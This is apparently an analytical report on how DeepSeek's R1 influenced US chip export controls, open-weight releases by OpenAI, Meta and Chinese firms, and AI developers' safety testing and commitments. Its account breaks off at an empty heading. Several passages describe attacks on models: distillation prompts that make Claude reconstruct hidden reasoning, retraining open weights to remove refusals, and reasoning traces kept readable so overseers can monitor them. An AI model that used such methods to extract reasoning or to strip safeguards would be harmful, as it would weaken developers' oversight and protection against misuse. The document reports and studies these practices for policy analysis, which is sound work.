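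The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip of the H200's class has fewer than 21,000 units, so the threshold is equal to more than

12,000,000 / 21,000 ≈ 570

such chips. A company that rented as many H200s as DeepSeek had H800s for V3 would be far over the limit. The rule also counts linked data centres as one, so a company can't simply divide its work between several sites.

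The administration added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also formally abolished most of Biden's diffusion rule. The House committee had asked for strict licensing for Singapore almost 22 months earlier, in its letter about R1, but the administration acted only after a scandal over diverted chips.

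That scandal involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned in November amid allegations of an affair with a Megaspeed executive. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. Republicans had also just lost both houses of Congress, and companies expected tougher oversight of chip policy.

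The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had traded away the H20 controls in 2025. The rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, so a summit does not always lead to looser controls. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List.

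More recent AI progress may also have played a part. The announcement contains the phrase "super intelligence" chips, and Rhodium Group describes a debate in Washington about AI that could soon build its own successors. But the stated aim was to stop companies from getting around existing controls, and the timing fits the scandal better than the release of any particular model.

### Two possible futures for the computing gap

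Rhodium Group estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies can use, counting what they rent. In its first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips from the big American cloud providers. In its second, the government cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. American computing power in 2030, as a multiple of China's, would be:

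| | China's own chip production grows slowly | China's own chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement of export controls gives the United States a larger lead whether or not China can make many chips itself, but enforcement makes a much bigger difference if China can't.

Suppose, as Nvidia argues, that strict controls would make China's production grow quickly, and that it would grow slowly under the deals. The US lead in 2030 would then be 5 times under either policy (bottom right and top left of the table), and in 2027 it would be larger under strict controls, at 12 times compared with 7. The disadvantage for the United States would come later, because China would have a strong chip industry that could keep growing and sell to other countries.

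These are one firm's projections. Rhodium Group itself expects something between the two, because Trump's advisers disagree and China could retaliate.

### Do controls raise or lower the risk?

People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about chip controls, and some think the controls intensify the race. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, told a House subcommittee that a "Cold War" over AI would benefit nobody, because people find other, cheaper ways to do things, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. Amodei's essay shows why China might react badly. In it, he hopes for a world in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI, perhaps for a long time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed this up as a preference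 for all-powerful American AI over all-powerful Chinese AI. Chinese leaders who took the essay seriously would have good reason to speed up their own AI development.

Others think controls give the leader room to slow down. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls. In this view, if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to require speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. Amodei's January 2025 essay instead treated the lead as an advantage to keep and extend, so the case for controls has changed as AI has advanced.

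A developer can pause without falling behind only for as long as its lead over its closest competitor. If an American company is seven months ahead of the best Chinese model but one month ahead of another American company, it can pause for only one month. Chip controls don't slow the other American company, so any lead they provide over China leaves room for caution only if American developers agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

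The politics of export controls can also discourage caution, because members of Congress win support for controls by warning that China is about to overtake the United States, and that warning makes it harder to ask American companies to slow down. Nobody has measured either effect. Beijing was trying to replace American chips before R1 and kept trying whether Washington tightened or relaxed the rules, so a single new control probably changes its plans less than either side assumes. The larger risk may be that the United States gains a lead through controls and uses none of it for safety.

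### What drove each decision

| Decision | Date | R1's effect | Main drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on the H20, then a licence requirement | January to April 2025 | Hastened | A proposal from Biden's time, pressure from Congress after R1, and the trade war |
| End of the diffusion rule | 13 May 2025 | Unaffected | Objections from industry and allies |
| Return of the H20 | July 2025 | Unaffected | Trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying |
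| Approval of the H200 | 8 December 2025, in force 15 January 2026 | Unaffected | Huawei's progress, lobbying and relations with Xi |
| Agencies' approval of blacklisting DeepSeek | 2025 | Initiated | DeepSeek's sudden prominence and its alleged military ties |
| Delay in blacklisting it | Until at least June 2026 | Unaffected | Fear of friction with Beijing |
| Rule on remote access | November 2026 | Unaffected | Diversion of chips through third countries |

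## When, how openly and at what price developers released models

R1 had little visible effect on when American companies released their models, but it changed how much some of them made public. OpenAI launched o3-mini on the schedule it had already announced. It then began to show users more of its models' reasoning, and in August 2025 it published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019. In China, Baidu dropped its opposition to open weights within a month of R1's release. Meta, the leading American advocate of open weights, later moved away from releasing them.

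### What the dates settle about o3-mini

On 17 January, before R1's release, Altman posted that o3-mini would launch in about two weeks, and OpenAI kept to that schedule. So R1's release can't be the reason OpenAI built the model or aimed for the end of January.

R1 could still have moved the launch by a few days. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had brought it forward, which OpenAI denied. AI companies often miss their own dates, so the launch may have been slipping into February until worry about DeepSeek led OpenAI to meet the date it had already promised.

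On the evening of 27 January, Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would speed up some launches ("we will pull up some releases"), according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He did not say which ones. Deep Research, which OpenAI announced six days later, may have been one of them, since the company had never given a date for it. The full version of o3 is less likely. Altman said on 31 January that it was more than a few weeks but less than a few months away. He later dropped the plan to release it separately, then revived it, and it came out on 16 April.

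The dates make it more plausible that R1 influenced who could use o3-mini. After Altman's post of 17 January, Windows Central said it was still unclear whether people without a subscription would get the model. On 23 January, three days after R1's release and four days before the crash, Altman announced that they would. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users* (2025) reproduces the post, which also promised "tons of o3-mini usage" to subscribers on the $20 plan. Those subscribers had been allowed 50 messages a day with o1-mini. OpenAI first raised the limit to 100, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out o3-mini AI model for free and paid ChatGPT users*, and then launched o3-mini with a limit of 150.

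OpenAI might have done all this without DeepSeek. o3-mini was cheaper to run than o1, and OpenAI had given free users a strong model before, with GPT-4o in May 2024. But DeepSeek was offering a reasoning model free in its app that week, and Microsoft also responded with free access. According to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, Microsoft had just made o1, which OpenAI charged for, free in its Copilot assistant. R1 probably hastened free access to reasoning models, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

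OpenAI also had a new justification for launching o3-mini. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* reports that the day before the launch, the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told CNBC that its mission was "to make sure the U.S. wins this race". Someone who heard only that interview could easily have thought o3-mini was a response to R1.

### Prices

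o3-mini was far cheaper than o1 but still cost twice as much as R1. The last column gives the cost of a question with 1,000 tokens of input and 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One long question |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 2.2 cents |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | 4.5 cents |
| o1-mini | $3 | $12 | 12.3 cents |
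| o1 | $15 | $60 | 61.5 cents |

OpenAI priced o3-mini 63% below o1-mini, the model it replaced, based on the o1-mini prices in *Reasoning in High Gear*. The Decoder's figure of 93% exaggerates the cut because it compares o3-mini with o1.

OpenAI's prices were already falling quickly. The company said its price per token had dropped by 95% since GPT-4 launched in March 2023, which is roughly a fivefold fall each year. At that rate, a model released in January 2025 would have been a little less than 50% cheaper than o1-mini was in September 2024, so o3-mini's price cut was somewhat steeper than the trend. OpenAI clearly did not try to match DeepSeek's price. R1 might still account for the steeper cut, but so might a more efficient model, and OpenAI had published no price for o3-mini before R1 came out.

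OpenAI made the biggest later cut in June 2025, reducing the price of o3 by 80%. It said it had found more efficient ways to run the model. Google and others were selling cheap reasoning models by then, so there is no particular reason to connect this cut with R1.

### Why OpenAI hid its models' reasoning, and why it showed more

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users when it introduced the model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring among the factors in that decision. OpenAI hoped to catch a model planning to manipulate people by reading its reasoning. That works only if the model writes its reasoning freely, so the company did not want to train it to make the text polite or harmless. Without that training, the text might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see.

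The competitive reason was distillation, because a competitor's model learns much more from worked solutions, which show the steps, than from final answers alone. DeepSeek trained its six small models to reason using examples generated by R1, and used no reinforcement learning on them.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but competitors may have trained on it anyway. In December 2024, Gruber (2024) quoted a report in The Information that researchers at OpenAI believed competitors were already doing so. *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI had threatened to ban users who tried to get o1 to reveal its reasoning.

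R1 weakened OpenAI's case for hiding its models' reasoning. Anyone who wanted reasoning to train on could now take it from R1, whose licence allows this, so secrecy protected only whatever OpenAI's models did better. Users had also discovered that they liked reading the steps. On 31 January, while answering questions on Reddit with some colleagues, Altman promised a more detailed view of the reasoning and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. Weil was more hesitant, writing that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", but that heavy users wanted to see it and OpenAI would look for a balance.

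The new display arrived within a week. Jackson reports that OpenAI still hid the original text. Another processing step simplified it, removed anything unsafe and translated it into the user's language. Some users were disappointed, and one quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* complained that it was "still a summary". So R1 prompted the change, but the change was small and kept the main protection against distillation.

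R1's display of its full reasoning did not start a lasting trend. Google later replaced the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a summary, which angered developers who had used the text to find errors in their applications, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but when it released Claude 4 that May, it began summarising the longer passages.

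Fear of distillation grew afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes about 150,000 of these, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produced a new chain of thought even when the original was hidden. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for such training, so at least one American developer was becoming more guarded a year after R1.

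### American companies sell access to R1

American cloud companies soon began offering R1. Microsoft added it to its Azure catalogue on 29 January 2025, nine days after the release, and Amazon followed a day later. Also on 29 January, OpenAI, whose largest investor was Microsoft, accused DeepSeek of copying its models.

Cloud companies hosted R1 quickly because its licence was free, its weights were online, and the companies earn money from computing time whichever model their customers choose. R1's release clearly led to these decisions, since there was nothing to host before it existed, but the decisions are weak evidence about US–China competition. Companies that believed they were in a national contest with China might have hesitated to distribute China's best model.

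In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 retrained to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. This use of the licence was popular, but it also showed that someone with a model's weights can easily change what it refuses to discuss. The same kind of retraining can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

### OpenAI returns to open weights

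In the same Reddit session, a user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights. He replied that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) attributed the remark to the DeepSeek shock. Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that releasing weights was not the company's highest priority. Weil wrote that OpenAI had made no final decision, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*.

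OpenAI's priorities changed over the next two months. In February Altman asked his followers on X whether they would prefer an open model as good as o3-mini or one small enough for a phone, and they chose the o3-mini-level model. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months". He wrote that the company had been thinking about it for a long time, but "now it feels important to do" (VentureBeat's *OpenAI to release open source model as AI economics force strategic shift*).

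Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model from June to later in the summer, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. He postponed it again in July for more safety tests. OpenAI published two models on 5 August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as R1, and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It nearly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's paid models, on reasoning tests. The smaller one was about as good as o3-mini and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Unlike OpenAI's paid models, both show their full reasoning.

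OpenAI gave practical and political reasons for releasing open-weight models. It said that some organisations can't send their data to an outside company, that others can't afford to, and that researchers could use the visible reasoning to develop ways of monitoring models. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) makes the political case. It calls AI models "a form of soft power" and argues that the country whose models spread most widely will set the standards for everyone else. OpenAI hoped that free American models would persuade undecided countries to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". It also cited the White House's AI Action Plan, which had endorsed open weights two weeks earlier, though neither document names DeepSeek.

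OpenAI had previously cited China as one reason it could not release open models, saying Chinese companies would use them to improve their own, as Goldman (2025) recalls in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*. On the day of Altman's announcement, Lehane tried to combine the arguments for open and closed models. He wrote that open models would spread democratic AI, and closed ones would protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, said of OpenAI, "They're definitely talking out of both sides."

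Rao did not think OpenAI's decision to release an open model was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. Banks wanted models that kept customer data in house, and manufacturers wanted models inside machines with no internet connection. OpenAI couldn't serve either with ChatGPT. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester said an open model would let OpenAI sell complete systems to large customers without relying on another company's model for the parts that had to run on site. Meta was another factor, because it had most of the influence over Western developers who used open models. Altman mocked Meta's licence, which restricts companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

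But these reasons all existed in 2024, and OpenAI had not acted on them. R1 better explains the timing. Altman also told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", and a company with a smaller lead has less to lose by giving an older model away. R1 probably hastened OpenAI's plan. It is also defensible to say that R1 initiated the plan, since nobody outside OpenAI had seen one before R1, but that would mean disbelieving Altman's statement that the idea was old.

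*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known design features in gpt-oss, so that competitors would learn nothing from the weights. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5, but kept its weights private. It also declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, leaving that to others.

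### Meta moves away from openness

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer and that keeping American models closed would not stop China from obtaining them. R1 could have been a success for this view, especially since DeepSeek had built two of its six small models on Llama.

R1 also embarrassed Meta, because a Chinese company now had a better open model. In late January, the press reported that teams at Meta were studying how DeepSeek had kept its costs down. On 29 January, Zuckerberg told investors he expected one open-source standard to emerge worldwide and said it should be American. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights on 5 April, as it had long planned, but the model disappointed many developers.

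Meta then began to move away from releasing its models openly. Zuckerberg spent heavily that summer on a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, the executive who had run an advertisement about an "AI war". On 30 July he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private.

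In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was publishing model weights, citing competition with China, while Meta was preparing to stop. This contrast weakens the claim that R1 pushed American companies towards openness. R1 may have contributed to Meta's change by reducing the prestige of having the best open model, but nobody at Meta publicly blamed DeepSeek, and Llama 4's poor reception and the cost of the new laboratory are enough to explain it.

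### Did R1 make Chinese developers open?

Open weights were already common in China before R1 came out. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023 and released the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024. Zhipu also had open models in 2023, and MiniMax published the weights of its main model in mid-January 2025, a few days before R1. Goldman's claim that many Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, followed R1's example is therefore only partly right.

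Alibaba did not become more open in the short run either. On 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, it announced Qwen2.5-Max, its strongest model at the time, but kept the weights private. Announcing it when most of the country was on holiday suggests that Alibaba was in a hurry, but the company evidently did not conclude from R1 that it had to release the weights of its best model.

Baidu made the clearest shift towards open release. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued throughout 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, Baidu said it would publish the weights of its next Ernie model, and it did so on 30 June. Li told investors in February that the company had learned from DeepSeek how much open release helps a model spread. Moonshot withheld the weights of Kimi k1.5, which came out on the same day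 as R1, but published those of Kimi K2 in July.

Developers released more models of every kind after R1. According to Hugging Face's review of the following year, Baidu went from no models on Hugging Face's site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight or nine times as many as before. These counts include small and minor models, so they overstate the growth in important ones.

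Chinese companies also had reasons unrelated to R1 for releasing open models. Foreign customers who would not send data to China could run an open model themselves. A developer short of chips could let others supply the computing power. The 2024 price war had also made it hard to earn much from selling access, so developers had less income to lose. R1 showed that openness could make an unknown company famous in a week. It probably sped up a shift that Alibaba and DeepSeek had begun, and it led Baidu to change its policy.

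### Are open weights a risky choice?

The case against open weights is mostly about control. Anthropic could trace the accounts it accused of distillation and watch MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, whereas DeepSeek cannot know what people do with R1 on their own computers. Altman acknowledged part of the problem in March 2025, when he promised extra safety work on OpenAI's open model because people would modify it after release (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025)). Anthropic adds that models distilled from American ones are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, and that publishing the distilled models' weights spreads dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. The point about control holds even though Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in making it.

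Supporters reply that open models have legitimate uses. Lambert, in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, describes a large demand for capable small models that customers can run privately, and also expects benefits in transparency. Outside researchers can test an open model without the developer's permission and repeat each other's experiments on an identical copy, which they can't do with a closed model once the company has replaced or withdrawn it. Open weights also keep a few companies from deciding who may use AI. The OECD's *AI openness* reports that some people welcomed gpt-oss as a gain for transparency, while others feared it would speed up malicious use.

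Much of the disagreement is about what a new release should be compared with. If a criminal can download R1, an American model of similar ability gives him little he did not already have. This marginal-risk argument supported releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI had also retrained the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell below the company's threshold for high risk.

The weakness of the argument is that each release raises the standard for the next. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that makes an attacker 5% more effective than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. Together they have made the attacker

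1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times as effective, an increase of 63% that nobody decided on. R1 could have this effect on other developers' decisions even if none of them feared losing to China, simply because it made their own releases look safer by comparison.

Developers also cannot recall published weights if a test missed something. For models as capable as R1 and gpt-oss, the benefits probably outweighed the added danger, and neither release has led to a catastrophe. But that judgement depends on how capable the models are, and a developer that publishes weights because its competitors do has not shown that its next, stronger model will be safe to publish.

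### The verdicts

| Decision | Date | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date of o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Unaffected | OpenAI had announced it before R1 |
| Free access and higher limits for o3-mini | 23–31 January 2025 | Hastened | OpenAI announced them only after R1, though o3-mini's low cost made them likely anyway |
| Price of o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Unaffected | It was close to OpenAI's existing trend and twice R1's price |
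| American hosting of R1 | From 29 January 2025 | Initiated | Cloud companies had a free model to sell |
| More detailed view of OpenAI's reasoning | February 2025 | Initiated | Altman credited R1 |
| Baidu's move to open weights | 14 February 2025 | Initiated | Li reversed his position and cited DeepSeek |
| Other Chinese open-weight releases | 2025 | Hastened | The practice was older, but more companies adopted it |
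| Release of gpt-oss | Announced 31 March, released 5 August 2025 | Hastened | R1 made an old idea urgent, with help from customers and Meta |
| Meta's move away from open weights | July 2025 to April 2026 | Unaffected | Llama 4's reception and Meta's new laboratory explain it better |

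## Safety testing and safety commitments at AI developers

R1's clearest effect on safety work was to prompt more tests, mainly of DeepSeek's own models. If R1 also convinced American developers that they might lose to China, safety work was an obvious place to save time, because customers rarely notice a shorter test. Several developers did shorten tests, publish safety reports late or loosen their commitments in the year or so after R1's release, but they attributed these changes to competition in general or to practical reasons, never to DeepSeek. Most of the pressure came from other American companies.

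### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, and that OpenAI was also putting fewer resources into testing. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called the haste reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Another, who had worked on GPT-4, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

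OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods. Days later, it gave a longer explanation in a new version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Reasoning models gain new abilities with less training than older models needed, so OpenAI could launch improvements more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. It would occasionally check the automated results using slower methods, such as laboratory studies and work with outside experts.

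OpenAI's frequent launches plausibly made six months of safety testing for each product impractical. Between 31 January and 16 April 2025, it launched o3-mini, Deep Research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, so giving each six months would have meant testing all six at once. But OpenAI chose to launch that often, and automated tests find only the dangers their designers thought of.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI rushed its testing. According to City AM, OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) singles out open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives because it is a short summary of other people's reporting.

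OpenAI's tests were also getting shorter before R1. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that spring. Outside researchers had at most four weeks to test o3-mini, from 20 December 2024 to 17 January 2025, a period that included Christmas. R1 may have made OpenAI hurry more in the spring of 2025, but the company had stopped allowing six months for tests well before then.

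### OpenAI's clause about other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only the worst dangers, such as those that could kill or severely injure thousands of people. OpenAI checks new models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it could help people with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI has promised not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could create a new kind of danger, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

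The April 2025 version contains an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
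- It must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and asked for the view of Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

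The argument for the clause is that one company's strict safeguards achieve little if a dangerous user can switch to a competitor's model. The overall risk is hard to judge because it depends on how dangerous users choose their models.

In this illustration with invented numbers, four developers have equally capable models. Three block 99% of dangerous requests and the fourth blocks 50%. The three careful developers then lower their rates to 60% one after another, each citing the fourth. The table shows how often a dangerous request succeeds.

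| Developers that have lowered their safeguards | User who finds the weakest model | User who picks a model at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 43% |

A developer that expects every dangerous user to find the weakest model can conclude, each time it lowers its own safeguards, that it has made nothing worse. If it expects people to use whatever model they already have, it should not lower its safeguards at all. Safeguards may also stay low after the fourth developer improves to 99%, because each of the other three can still point to the other two and would stay ahead of them by blocking 61%. Weak safeguards could spread from one developer to the rest in this way even if none of them feared losing to China.

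The framework also has a less conspicuous provision under which the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI attached none of the four conditions to this provision, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a decision without any public announcement.

The framework mentions a growing number of developers and "continual frontier AI proliferation", which fits DeepSeek and several others, but it does not name a competitor or a country. R1 was too weak to trigger the clause, since it was about as capable as o1, which OpenAI had rated below High.

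The idea also predated R1. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government.

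### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

On 4 February 2025, eight days after Nvidia's shares fell, Google removed a passage called "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that the passage covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons. Google dropped a promise about surveillance at the same time. Pichai had announced both commitments in 2018, after employees protested Google's work for the Pentagon.

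Google referred reporters to its post *Responsible AI*, by Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. Many readers must have thought of DeepSeek that week, as Google may have expected.

But Google already had reasons to drop the pledge before R1. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering them Claude through Palantir. Google's pledge now put it at a disadvantage in competing for the same customers. The new administration may also have influenced the decision. Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier (Fortune, 2025).

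### Late and missing safety reports

When they release an important model, developers usually publish a system card (Google calls it a model card) describing how they tested the model and what dangers they found. Google, OpenAI and xAI promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about such work. In spring 2025, they published some of their reports late or not at all.

| Product | Release | Safety report |
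|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |

Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not advanced enough to need a report. OpenAI at first offered Deep Research only to subscribers paying $200 a month. xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May for a finished safety policy. None of the three companies blamed competition.

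OpenAI said it had tested Deep Research before the launch, and the late report doesn't prove otherwise. But nobody outside the company could check that claim when the first customers began using the product. Deep Research is also the most likely case of R1 having an effect, because it may have been one of the launches Altman brought forward. If so, OpenAI may have delayed the report to save time.

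Google's delays are harder to connect with DeepSeek. The company announced Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, before R1's release, and in early April 2025 it still had not published a safety report for that model either.

### Anthropic ends its pause commitment

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It later described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

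Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy does not mention DeepSeek or China.

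In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy had become hard to follow:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer studies gave unclear results, and by the time they finished, stronger models were available.
- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".
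- The political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on the government to hold other developers to the same standard.

Only the political reason is connected to R1, and only loosely. R1 gave officials a new argument for putting competitiveness first, but Trump had already chosen to do so before the release. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, since roughly the time of R1's release, but he has said that his main reason was to correct flaws in the old policy's design.

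The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2024 footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic therefore made its largest written concession to competitors' behaviour before R1 came out.

Until 2026, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did less. Its new approach differs mainly in starting with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If it is about to develop a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still includes an appendix of such commitments.

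Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the new policy at first but came to see it as better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything.

Anthropic had also made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, about four months after R1's release and eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, which no longer covered sophisticated employees who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic said that the relevant dangers hardly depended on theft by employees. It did not mention competitors, although the timing suggests that the approaching launch played a part.

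### Where developers took more care

Outside testing of o3-mini had finished before R1 came out, and OpenAI did not bring the launch forward from its planned date. In the system card, OpenAI rated o3-mini "Medium" for autonomy because it was better at coding and research engineering. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI was evidently willing to publish an unflattering result during the excitement over DeepSeek, but the rating did not delay the release because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release Medium models.

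Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025, four months after R1's release. It had no proof that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, but it could no longer make a strong case that the model would be of little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. As a precaution, it turned on filters that block dangerous requests and answers, even though people could already run R1 without such filters.

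OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were published. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if the company intends to publish a model's weights, its tests should include retraining the model, since an attacker could do the same.

To simulate an attacker, OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as good as the company could at biology and hacking tasks. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek's. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had. Outside experts reviewed the method.

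There are two reasons for caution about this result. OpenAI says in the framework that a single round of testing shows only the minimum a model can do, because people later find ways to get more out of it. Because Chinese models were already available, gpt-oss also looked like a smaller step than it otherwise would have. R1 therefore helped bring about unusually thorough tests and also made them easier to pass.

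### What tests of DeepSeek's models found

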